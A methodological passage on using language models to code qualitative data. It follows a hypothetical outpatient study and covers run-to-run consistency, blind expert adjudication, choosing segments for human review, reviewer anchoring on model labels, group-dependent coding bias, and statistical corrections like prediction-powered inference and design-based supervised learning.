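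Five runs are a compromise. If a segment gets the less common code in 20 percent of runs, the chance of seeing both codes is 48 percent with three runs, 67 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. Someone who knows the codebook should confirm that each rewording keeps the original meaning, because a version that drops an exclusion rule also tests a change in the coding rules.

Suppose that over the five runs, 174 segments always get a 0, 16 always get a 1 and ten flip between the two. Six of the ten split four to one and the other four split three to two. The average pairwise agreement is high, at 0.98, but most of it comes from segments about parking and opening hours. Of the 26 segments that get a 1 at least once, ten flip, and for a rare code this proportion is more informative than the average agreement.

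The five runs also give the team a baseline for the other tests. If a reworded prompt produces the same codes as the original on 97 percent of segments, the wording has made little difference. If agreement drops to 90 percent, or one version yields 50 percent more cost barriers, the code depends on something the entry doesn't specify.

The team then reads the ten segments whose code changed between runs and the model's reasons. If several raise the same question, such as whether a patient who delayed a refill by two days "went without" care, the entry needs a rule, and the team repeats the five runs after adding it. If the segments have nothing in common, they are probably borderline. The team can then run the full data three times, keep the majority code, and have a person read the segments with a split vote. At the rate in this example, that would be about 150 of the 5,200 segments, or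 two and a half hours of reading.

If the model still applies a code inconsistently to a third or more of the passages it might fit after two revisions, voting across runs would only hide the problem. The team should apply that code by hand, or merge it with a neighbouring code that the model keeps confusing it with if the research question doesn't require separating the two.

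## Handling disagreement and human review

The outpatient team's model and human coders gave different codes to 16 of the 200 segments in the validation sample. So far the team has counted all 16 as the model's errors, but some could just as well be the coders'. The team needs a fair way to determine who was wrong in each case, and must also decide which of the model's 5,200 codes a person should check before the analysis.

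### When an expert judges both sides blind

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, three people and five models coded 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant for schools. The codebook had 72 codes, and a message could receive any number of them. The three people had all studied education and had practised together for three rounds. The models received the whole codebook, with definitions the coders had written.

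The models did poorly on the usual measure, Jaccard similarity, which is the overlap between two sets of codes. It averaged 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model. An expert with a doctorate in education and teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing where either set came from. Both sets in a pair were for the same message, and the expert could prefer one, accept both or reject both. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert preferred one set in 515 of these pairs and chose the person's set in 265 of those 515, or 51.5 percent.

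This is practically an even split, but it averages over models that did very differently:

| Model | Share of decided comparisons won against people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

With just over 100 decided comparisons per model, only the last two results are far enough from 50 percent that chance wouldn't easily explain the difference. The 51.5 percent average would have been different with five other models, so it doesn't show that models in general code as well as people.

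The researchers also ranked all eight coders with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each one a score based on wins and losses. The scores translate into chances of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, scored 0.351, while the best person scored 0.288 and GPT-4o scored −0.524. The expert would therefore prefer Opus to the best person about 52 percent of the time, and Opus to GPT-4o about 71 percent of the time. Choosing GPT-4o instead of Opus would have lowered a team's score far more than choosing the best person instead of Opus.

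To see which codes each side applied better, the researchers counted how often the expert agreed with codes that appeared in only one of the two sets.

| Code | Expert's support when a model applied it | When a person applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and deep questions | 65% | 23% |
| Research and source analysis | 62% | 33% |
| English language skills | 61% | 30% |
| Planning an entire lesson | 56% | 32% |
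| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
| Multimedia in teaching | 35% | 71% |
| Writing summative assessments | 21% | 75% |
| Support tiered by pupils' level | 27% | 86% |

The human coders had agreed with each other about as well as usual on language skills and lesson planning, with Jaccard similarities of 0.48 and 0.50. An outside expert found that they had used both codes too rarely, which was not apparent from their agreement scores. The models did worst on codes that depend on a teacher's unstated purpose. For example, a teacher who asks for ten questions on fractions may not say whether they are for practice or for a final grade.

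The study's main weakness is that it had only one judge. The three coders often disagreed even after training, so a second expert might well have disagreed with the first. The researchers acknowledge that another expert could have sided with the coders. The study shows that a knowledgeable outsider can prefer a model's codes to ones that trained people agree on, but not that the people were wrong.

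The results for single codes are even less reliable. The expert chose between whole sets, so a code could win or lose because of the other codes in its set, and half of the codes had about 18 disputed cases or fewer. The expert may also have favoured larger sets. The three best models averaged 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message and people averaged 1.52, while GPT-4o left 41 percent of the messages without any code.

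### Settling disputes without favouring the model

The outpatient team could ask a third person who knows the codebook to decide its 16 disputed segments. If this person agrees with the model's codes on five of them, four coded 1 and one coded 0, precision rises from 0.57 to 0.71 and recall from 0.80 to 0.87. The model would then meet both of the team's targets with its codes unchanged.

Even if all five corrections are right, a review limited to disagreements can only move the figures in the model's favour, because nobody looks for mistakes that the model and the coders share. The third person should therefore also code the 16 segments that both sides coded 1 and, say, 40 of the 168 that both coded 0. The team mixes these with the disputed segments and removes all earlier codes. Coding the resulting 72 segments takes a little over an hour, and the team can weight the 40 sampled segments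 to represent all 168.

*AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the narrower procedure, reviewing only disagreements, to build its human reference codes. A researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled 1,881 messages from tutors in online maths sessions. They disagreed on 501, and a reviewer who didn't know who had assigned each label sided with Gemini on 53 percent of these. This is a second blind reviewer who showed little preference between a person and a model. But the labels on which Gemini and the researcher agreed became reference codes without review, including any that were wrong.

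### Choosing what people review

If the error rates from the validation sample hold for the full data, the outpatient team's model will wrongly apply "cost barrier" to about 312 segments and miss it in about 104. The team can look for these 416 errors in several ways.

| What people review | Segments | Time for one reader | Errors within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,200 | 87 hours | All 416 |
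| A random tenth | 520 | Just under 9 hours | About 42 |
| Every segment coded 1 | 728 | 12 hours | The 312 wrong 1s, but none of the missed cost barriers |
| Segments where the model reports low confidence | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | Errors the model was unsure about |
| Segments where several models differ | Depends on the models | Depends on the models | Errors the models don't share |

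Reviewing every segment uses up most of the time the model saved. Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors, but it lets the team estimate how many remain in the rest of the data, which no selective method can do alone. Reading every segment coded 1 is the best use of a few hours if the team mainly wants to quote or study the cost barriers it has found. But a count based on this review will be too low, because the review removes the wrong 1s and leaves the wrong 0s in place.

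#### Low confidence

Researchers can prompt the model to rate its confidence in each code from 0 to 1. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, a model's codes matched those of human coders in 66 percent of cases where it rated its confidence at least 0.9, and in 29 percent of cases where it rated its confidence below 0.7.

How well reported confidence predicted agreement with people depended on the model. For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement rose steadily from 17 percent in the lowest confidence band to 83 percent in the highest. Gemini 3.5 Flash reported confidence below 0.7 for under 9 percent of its codes, and between 0.5 and 0.9 its confidence was almost unrelated to whether people agreed. GPT-4o never reported more than 0.9, so a rule to review everything below 0.9 could have sent people practically every code it assigned. These figures measure agreement with people, which is an unreliable guide to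 quality according to the same study. They also cover only codes that a model applied, so they can't show whether low confidence would help find codes it missed.

In the outpatient study, the model could report its confidence in a 0 as well as in a 1. The team can use the validation sample to test whether these confidence scores help locate errors. If 12 of the 16 disputed segments are among the 30 with the lowest confidence, reviewing low-confidence segments in the full data will probably catch most errors. If only two or three are, the scores are of little use for choosing which segments to review.

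The prompt can also let the model decline to answer. Kim and Mitchell had two copies of GPT-4o mini code each passage and gave them "undecidable" as a third option. Where one copy chose it, or the two contradicted each other, accuracy averaged only 0.60, so a person should review passages like these.

#### Disagreement between models

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, when only one of the five models applied a code, people had also applied it in 12 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for three models and 63 percent for all five. A code that only one model assigns is therefore a good candidate for review, but agreement among all five doesn't guarantee that a person would assign the same code. The models can also miss codes together. Of the codes that people had assigned, 32 percent were assigned by no model. In the outpatient study, every model might return a 0 for the patient who said,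 "I let my prescriptions sit till the calves sold," and reviewers who checked only disagreements would not read that segment.

People also tend to disagree on segments that models code differently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that experts agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60 percent of the time where the models differed. A single reviewer's answer therefore does little to settle how such a text should be coded, so two people should code it separately and discuss any differences.

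There is also some evidence that people are most useful on difficult text. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), experts rated codes that people and models had invented for single sentences. They rated the models' codes higher on easy sentences and the people's codes higher on complex ones. However, inventing a code is a different task from applying a fixed one.

For the outpatient team, it seems best to review all 728 segments that the model coded 1, any 0 that a second company's model codes 1, and 200 random segments from the remaining zeros. If the second model adds 150 segments, one reader would need about 18 hours to review all 1,078. The random sample gives a rough estimate of how many cost barriers both models missed.

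### Letting models check each other

Human coders discuss their disagreements, and several researchers have had models do the same. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six small open models, which applied eight codes to 579 segments from maths tutoring. Two copies of a model coded each segment and criticised each other's codes, and a third copy decided if they couldn't agree. In some versions, the researchers prompted a copy to be bold or empathetic.

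The researchers compared the final codes from the discussion with those of a single copy for 432 combinations of model, code, personality and temperature. A single copy did significantly better in 65 of them, and discussion did significantly better in 5, all of which used the same model and code. The transcripts may explain why discussion rarely helped. The researchers read 900 turns from the one model that did better with discussion, and found that the copies gave a reason only about 80 times and sometimes discussed sentences that were not in the segment.

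Discussion might still help stronger models. The best of the six matched the human codes in 90 percent of yes-no decisions, but always answering no would have matched about 92 percent, since a code applied to only 7.6 percent of segments on average. The codebook was also well tested, which left less for discussion to clarify, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same things.

Kim and Mitchell got more encouraging results by having two copies of GPT-4o mini discuss each conflict for up to three rounds and write a new rule whenever they agreed. The copies then recoded all the data with the discussions and rules in the prompt. This second coding tended to be more accurate for codes whose discussions were longer and more often ended without agreement. Kim and Mitchell think that arguing over borderline cases brings out details about what a code does and doesn't cover. That is plausible,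 but these are correlations across 20 codes, and something else about the codes with long discussions may explain the higher accuracy. The copies also repeated themselves and asked far fewer questions than people do.

The largest gain came from a simpler procedure, in which a model checked its own labels. Ahtisham and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label each of the tutors' messages with one of 11 codes. Either the same model or a different one then compared each label with the codebook and kept or changed it. Average kappa was 0.32 without a check, 0.64 when the model checked its own labels and 0.44 when another model did. Results with a second model depended on the pair. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, while GPT-5 sometimes made Gemini's worse.

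However, the 0.32 is suspiciously low. When the reference codes were produced, Gemini's labels matched them on every message where Gemini and the researcher agreed and on 53 percent of the rest, which must come to about 88 percent of all messages. Yet when Gemini labelled the same messages again for the experiment, its agreement with the reference codes was as low as the other two models'. Something seems to have gone wrong in the experiment's first pass, and the self-check may have done little more than correct it. The reference codes may also favour Gemini, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because the other two models improved as well.

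A self-check adds one call per segment, so the outpatient team can easily try it on its 60 development segments. The team may gain less than Ahtisham and colleagues did, because its prompt already tells the model to compare the passage with the rules before choosing a code. A debate between models takes more calls, and the evidence for it is weaker. For a small team, it is probably most useful for producing arguments about a few difficult segments, which people can read when they revise the codebook.

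### What a visible label does to the reviewer

Many review tools show the model's code next to the text and ask a person to accept or change it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects people's answers in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, using 20 codes. Some saw only the quote, and others also saw the labels GPT-4 had given it.

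| | Without GPT-4's labels | With GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's average F1, with the majority's labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The overlap was high whether or not people were told on screen that the labels came from an AI. People who saw the labels felt more confident but were no faster, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. "Basing decisions on data" was nearly five times as common, which could have led a researcher to a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

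Seeing GPT-4's labels may have helped the workers notice things they would otherwise have missed, so their new labels are not necessarily worse. But the new labels can't be used to measure GPT-4's accuracy, because its F1 rose by 0.32 without any change in its own labels. Seeing the model's labels also makes agreement between human coders misleading. When GPT-4's labels were highlighted on the screen, all five people chose the same label as GPT-4 in 38 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when they saw no labels. A high kappa between two reviewers who have both seen the model's codes may only show that both accepted them.

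Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to code interviews about AI policy in India with a fixed list of 20 topics. Each expert coded one interview with GPT-4's labels and one without. Average kappa between the experts and GPT-4 was 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. They also worked faster with the labels, at 225 words per minute instead of 96. The study was small, with four experts and four interviews, but agreement with GPT-4 was higher with the labels for every expert and every interview.

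Reviewers also catch some kinds of errors much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of the mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of the numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors they could recognise only by applying the written rules. Most mistakes in qualitative coding are of that last kind, though the study did not test coding itself. For example, a reviewer has to remember the rule about imagined costs to notice that a patient has only imagined missing a visit.

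In one experiment, people who had to enter the right number after rejecting a wrong one rejected fewer numbers, including fewer correct ones. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. A team should therefore make accepting a code take as much effort as rejecting it, for example by asking for a short reason in both cases, and shouldn't leave the review to the member most enthusiastic about AI.

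Showing people the model's labels can still be useful when the main risk is that they will overlook something. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), people marked which words in a sentence play which role in the event it describes. They covered more of the text when they started from a model's labels, but they were not noticeably faster.

These experiments support having reviewers code blind whenever their codes will be used to measure the model's accuracy or settle a dispute with it. This includes the validation sample and any random check of the finished data. If the only aim is to improve the final codes, the reviewer can record a code first, then see the model's code and reason before deciding. The team keeps both of the reviewer's answers to track how often reviewers switch codes after seeing the model's.

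The outpatient team should shuffle the 728 segments its model coded 1 together with the segments coded 0 that it has selected for review. A reviewer who gets the 1s as a separate batch knows the model's answer for every one, even if the screen doesn't show it.

### Learning from the disagreements

Disagreements can also show where a codebook needs work. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* describes a procedure in which experts review the passages that several models code differently, and their answers guide revisions to the codebook. The researchers first tried to do without experts by having models imitate an expert panel and having software revise the codebook automatically. Reviewing disputed passages is sensible for a small team with little time, since it is likely to reveal more gaps in the codebook than reviewing passages on which the models agree.

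*Exploring the Potential of Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Qualitative Analysis* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreements between human and model coding to extend a theory. The researchers studied the stigma of mental illness in conversations that 1,002 people had with a chatbot. People and a language model first coded the conversations using an established theory of stigma, which holds that people who blame someone for their illness feel and behave differently towards them. The researchers then developed new codes inductively, with the language model's help, from the passages where the two had disagreed. They found forms of implicit stigma in how people think, feel and act.

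Careful coders may disagree about a passage because none of the existing codes describes it well. Disagreement can also come from a vague definition or a tired coder's mistake, so someone has to read the passages before concluding that they show something new. A model that shares the public's prejudices might miss some of the stigma in the conversations.

Suppose one outpatient says, "My daughter loses a day's pay every time she drives me in, so I skip the check-ups." The model returns a 1 because the patient has missed care and someone has lost pay. Both coders choose 0 because the codebook only counts costs to the patient. The coders are right under the present rules, but if several disputed segments are like this one, the team has found that its codebook leaves out patients who go without care to spare their families the expense.

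The team could add a code for costs to relatives and leave "cost barrier" as it is. The new code would need its own prompt and validation. The team couldn't estimate how common the new code is from the disputed segments, because the model and the coders may have agreed on a 0 for similar statements from other patients.

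## Drawing conclusions from codes that contain errors

So far the outpatient team has looked at all 200 segments of its first validation sample together. But its research question is about the difference between urban and rural patients, and separating the two groups reveals a problem:

| | Urban | Rural | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments that people coded 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Segments that the model coded 1 | 9 | 19 | 28 |
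| Segments that both coded 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong 1s from the model | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 87% | 92% |

Human coders find cost barriers equally often in both groups, but the model's codes show a gap of 10 percentage points. The model misses two cost barriers in each group, so the gap comes almost entirely from its false positives. If false positives were unrelated to where patients live, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur in fewer than one in 100 samples. The split is probably uneven because rural patients talk more about fuel and long drives even when they got their care, and the model codes these complaints as cost barriers.

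At these rates, the model would code 234 of the 2,600 urban segments and 494 of the 2,600 rural ones as cost barriers. The usual 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about 8 to 12 points. That interval only allows for chance in which segments the team collected, so it makes the finding look more solid than it is. Collecting more segments would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true gap.

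### Random and systematic error

Some coding errors are unrelated to the comparison a team wants to make. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* calls error random if it comes from sources such as ambiguous passages or variation between runs. Systematic error is consistent and predictable, for instance when a model codes one group's speech less accurately.

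Suppose cost barriers really occurred in 10 percent of urban segments and 20 percent of rural ones. In both groups, the model finds 80 percent of them and wrongly codes 6.7 percent of the other segments. It would then report 14 percent for urban patients and 21.3 percent for rural patients. Both shares are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7.3. In general, when the error rates are the same in both groups:

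observed gap = (recall − share of other segments wrongly coded 1) × true gap

Here the multiplier is 0.80 − 0.067, or 0.73. If there is no true gap, one will appear only by chance. If there is a true gap, a model that does better than guessing can't reverse it. A larger sample makes the shrunken gap easier to detect but doesn't restore its size.

When error rates differ between groups, the observed gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. In the validation sample, the model wrongly applied the cost-barrier code to 1.1 percent of the urban segments that didn't mention cost barriers and 12.2 percent of the rural ones. If the true rates were 14 percent for urban patients and 10 percent for rural patients, the model's codes would give rates of about 12 and 19 percent, and the team would wrongly conclude that cost barriers were more common among rural patients.

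A more accurate coder can therefore distort conclusions more than a less accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate whether a new drug causes more adverse events than an older one. The true effect, a logistic regression coefficient, was about 1.0.

| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 15% of all records wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
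| Misses 25% of adverse events with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of adverse events with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second and third coders are almost equally accurate, but one makes the new drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found this problem in interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 applied 19 codes to each question and answer, using a definition and four explained examples per code. The researchers also trained a small classifier for each code on the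 sociologists' coding.

On 200 interviews held back for testing, F1 averaged 0.41 for ChatGPT, 0.54 for the classifiers and under 0.30 for both versions of Llama. The researchers then tested whether each method's errors were related to the speaker's refugee status, education, income and other characteristics. They found evidence of this in one of the 19 codes for the classifiers, about what would be expected by chance, and strong evidence in many codes for the language models.

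These errors changed the results. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's codes, hosts did so more often, though the difference was not significant. ChatGPT's codes also suggested that parents had low ambitions more often for sons than for daughters, which the sociologists' codes did not support. Even simple counts were misleading. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' codes and about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

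The classifiers are less practical than these results suggest. Holding back 200 of the hand-coded interviews left up to 589 for training, or roughly 7,400 questions and answers, which is more hand coding than the outpatient team would need for its entire dataset. Ashwin and colleagues first called training such a model "probably preferable" to using a language model, but in the 2025 journal version they say only that it may be. Translation may also have contributed to the errors, because the models were given English machine translations and some of the interviews had been in Rohingya.

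#### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are out of date, but newer models can also make errors that depend on the speaker. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One experiment used 35 short texts, each written in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English with the same content. All 19 models found anger more often in the African American Vernacular English versions, by 15 percentage points on average. They were also 77 points less likely to call the tone of these versions professional. In another experiment, changing only a person's first name had much smaller effects. For example, the models were 6 points less likely to code a person as self-disciplined if the name was typical of Black Americans.

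A researcher who used these models to code anger in interviews could therefore find a difference between two groups who had said the same things. The study had no human coders, so it doesn't show whether they would do better. The models also had to judge character and tone, which leaves more room for stereotypes than judging whether a patient missed an appointment.

*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result with more concrete codes. The data were 8,479 chat messages from 431 people who worked in teams on tasks such as choosing an apartment. ChatGPT sorted the messages into categories such as sharing information and asking for it, and its coding was as consistent across gender and racial groups as human coding was. However, the minority groups had only 32 to 36 people each.

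A comparison between groups can still be unfair even if the model agrees with people about equally often in each group. Suppose people find cost barriers in 10 of 100 urban segments and 10 of 100 rural ones. If the model misses 8 of the urban barriers and wrongly adds 8 rural ones, it agrees with people on 92 percent of segments in both groups, but it reports cost barriers in 2 percent of urban segments and 18 percent of rural ones. For each group, a team should compare the share of segments that people code 1 with the share that the model codes 1. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three models, similarly recommends checking whether a model changes the prevalence of the code that matters most to the study.

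Törnberg warns that comparing a model with human codes on a small sample is unlikely to reveal such errors. His method of changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest is more likely to find them. The outpatient team could rewrite "Parking there is a rip-off, but I go every month" as "Gas to get there is a rip-off, but I go every month." Both should get a 0. If the model returns 1 for many of the rural versions in a few dozen pairs, the team knows which error to fix.

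### How often the conclusion is wrong

Yang and Wang also repeated the analyses of two published studies using codes from eight open models. The first study was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 young pupils, where human scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also gave a positive effect, but a smaller one, from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human estimate, even though gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated best with the human scores.

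The second study tested whether Russian state television credits Russian officials with good economic news more often than it links them to bad news. The original human codes showed that it does. Codes from some models led to the same conclusion, but codes from two of the eight led to the opposite one. One of those two models was Gemma-3-27B, which had best preserved the finding in another study, so a team can't rely on a model's record elsewhere.

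Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how common such changes are in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models repeat them with several prompts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as the manifestos of two parties, once with the human codes and once with each set of model codes. They counted the model's result as wrong if it showed a significant difference that the human codes did not, missed a significant difference that the human codes showed, or reversed its direction.

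The best models gave the wrong conclusion in about 31 percent of cases, and the smallest models in about 50 percent. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the human codes showed a difference and hypotheses where they didn't. GPT-4o's codes produced a difference 26 percent of the time when the human codes showed none. When the human codes did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it 32 percent of the time and reversed it 4 percent of the time. Even when GPT-4o got the direction right, its estimate of the size of the difference was off by 40 percent on average.

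On one task, a model and prompt with a good F1 (0.93) still led to wrong conclusions about half the hypotheses. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

The figure for the outpatient study could be higher or lower than 31 percent. GPT-4o was among the strongest models tested, and the models had to answer within 20 tokens, so they had no room to reason first. About half the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, which few interview studies would do. Some of the disagreement near the threshold would also occur if a second group of people coded the same texts. On the other hand, the researchers had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so the models had an easier task than usual.

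#### Why better prompts gave little protection

Baumann and colleagues also examined what made a wrong conclusion more likely. Their statistical model explained about 15 percent of the variation. More than half of that 15 percent came from whether the human codes showed a significant difference, 21 percent from the task, and 8 percent from F1. Including examples in the prompt and describing the task in more detail together accounted for about 0.1 percent.

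Changing the prompt can change the codes and alter a particular result, although no style of prompt made wrong conclusions much rarer overall. By choosing among the 18 models and their prompts, a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where the human codes showed none. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70 percent. A team should therefore settle on its model and prompt before it compares the groups.

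The outpatient team's work on the codebook may still be useful despite this finding. Any improvement in accuracy from a better prompt counted towards F1 in this analysis, and the researchers compared prompts written in advance, without revising them after reading the errors. If the outpatient team clarifies its rule about complaints and 9 of the 11 wrong rural codes disappear, most of the false gap will disappear too.

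### Correcting the result with human codes

If people have coded a random sample, the team can estimate how far the model is off and subtract the error. The simplest version of this is prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = model's share in the remaining segments − (model's share − people's share in the human-coded sample)

People have coded 100 of the 2,600 rural segments. Suppose the model codes 19 percent of the other 2,500 as cost barriers, the same as in the sample, where people coded 10 percent. The model's share in the sample is too high by 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09, so the corrected rural share is 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10. For urban patients, the model's share was slightly too low, and the correction raises it from 0.09 to 0.10, which removes the false gap between the two groups.

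The correction is itself uncertain because it rests on 100 segments. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the truth because of chance in the sample. Without the model, the standard error for the rural share would be:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.030

With the correction, the team has to estimate the model's average excess. In the rural sample, the model's code was 1 too high for 11 segments and 1 too low for 2, so the variance of the difference is 0.13 − 0.09² = 0.122. The variance of the model's own codes is 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154. The standard error is:

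√(0.122 / 100 + 0.154 / 2,500) = 0.036

The team would have done better to ignore the model. Its codes differed from the human codes on 13 rural segments, while people found only 10 cost barriers, so the model's overcount of cost barriers is harder to estimate than their share.

#### Giving the model less weight

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight that determines how much the model's codes count:

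weighted share = people's share + weight × (model's share in the remaining segments − model's share in the human-coded sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the model's codes, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. If the model had coded 21 percent of the remaining rural segments instead of 19 percent, the simple correction would raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.12, while a weight of 0.38 would raise it only to about 0.108.

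The best weight depends on how closely the model's codes follow people's. Both coded 8 percent of the rural sample 1, while unrelated codes would overlap on 0.10 × 0.19 = 1.9 percent. The covariance is therefore 0.08 − 0.019 = 0.061. With *n* human-coded segments and *N* others, the formula given by Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, is:

weight = covariance / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the model's codes) = 0.061 / (1.04 × 0.154) = 0.38

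The standard error then falls to √((0.09 − 0.38 × 0.061) / 100) = 0.026, where 0.09 is the variance of the human codes. The same calculation for urban patients gives a weight of 0.83 and a standard error of 0.018. These are the results for both groups:

| Method | Urban share (standard error) | Rural share (standard error) | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's codes, uncorrected | 0.09 (0.006) | 0.19 (0.008) | 10 (8 to 12) |
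| 200 human codes alone | 0.10 (0.030) | 0.10 (0.030) | 0 (−8 to 8) |
| Simple correction | 0.10 (0.018) | 0.10 (0.036) | 0 (−8 to 8) |
| Weighted correction | 0.10 (0.018) | 0.10 (0.026) | 0 (−6 to 6) |

The weighted correction gives the best valid estimate, but it doesn't prove that the groups are the same. If there were a real gap of 5 points, the team would have roughly a one in three chance of detecting it, compared with one in five using the human codes alone.

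Without a model, people would have to code about 370 segments instead of 200 to get an interval as narrow as the weighted one. For this comparison, the model's 5,000 additional codes save each coder just under three hours. A more accurate model would save more time.

#### When the model adds nothing

With the simple correction, the model's codes help only if their differences from the human codes vary less than the human codes themselves. The differences do vary less for urban patients, but not for rural ones. With the weighted correction, the model's codes don't help if they are unrelated to the human codes, because the best weight is then zero.

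In practice, a weak relationship isn't enough, because the team has to estimate the weight from the human-coded sample, and an error in the weight can add more error to the result than the model's codes remove. Mani and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed data, the correlation between the two sets of codes must exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.10 with 100 human codes and 0.35 with ten. The outpatient team's correlations are 0.52 for rural patients and 0.83 for urban ones. The exact limit is different for codes of 1 and 0, but these correlations are comfortably high.

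Using the same segments to choose the weight and estimate the share can also make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues describe a remedy in which the team splits the human-coded sample in half, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates.

#### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a related method for analyses that include several variables, such as a patient's age and income as well as where they live. It gives every segment a new value to use in place of its code:

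new value = predicted human code + (human code − predicted human code) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to segments that people have coded. The prediction comes from a small statistical model, trained on other human-coded segments to predict how people tend to code, given the language model's code and the other variables.

For example, people agreed with the model on 8 of the 19 rural segments that it coded 1, so the prediction for such a segment is about 0.42. Each rural segment had a 100 in 2,600, or 1 in 26, chance of being selected for hand coding. If a person coded the segment 0, its new value is 0.42 + 26 × (0 − 0.42), or about −10.5. If a person coded it 1, the value is about 15.5. A segment that nobody coded by hand keeps its 0.42. These values mean little for single segments, but their average over all 2,600 is 0.10. The team uses them in its regression like any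 other outcome.

The method works even if the language model is badly wrong, but the team must know each segment's chance of being selected for review, and that chance can't be zero. The team can oversample segments that the model coded 1 if it also draws some of the others at random, but it can't review only the segments that look doubtful. It also can't use segments that helped it revise the prompt, because the correction would then probably be too small.

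#### How well corrections work in practice

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, tested both methods on four datasets that experts had coded in full. On average, both methods came closer to the result from the full expert codes than a sample of expert codes alone did. Design-based supervised learning did best overall, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert sample alone, for reasons the researchers could not identify. They did not test samples of fewer than 200 expert codes because the methods became unstable below that size.

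Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about statistical corrections. When they combined human and model codes without a correction, they found false differences in 30 to 38 percent of cases. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced this rate, and a similar method brought it down to the intended 5 percent. But the corrected analyses also missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human codes and no model codes led to the fewest wrong conclusions, though about 20 percent of those conclusions were still wrong.

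The two studies may be compatible. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how accurate the estimates were, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether results were statistically significant. An estimate can become more accurate and still have a confidence interval that includes zero. Correcting for coding errors removes false certainty, but a small human-coded sample often can't support a definite answer.

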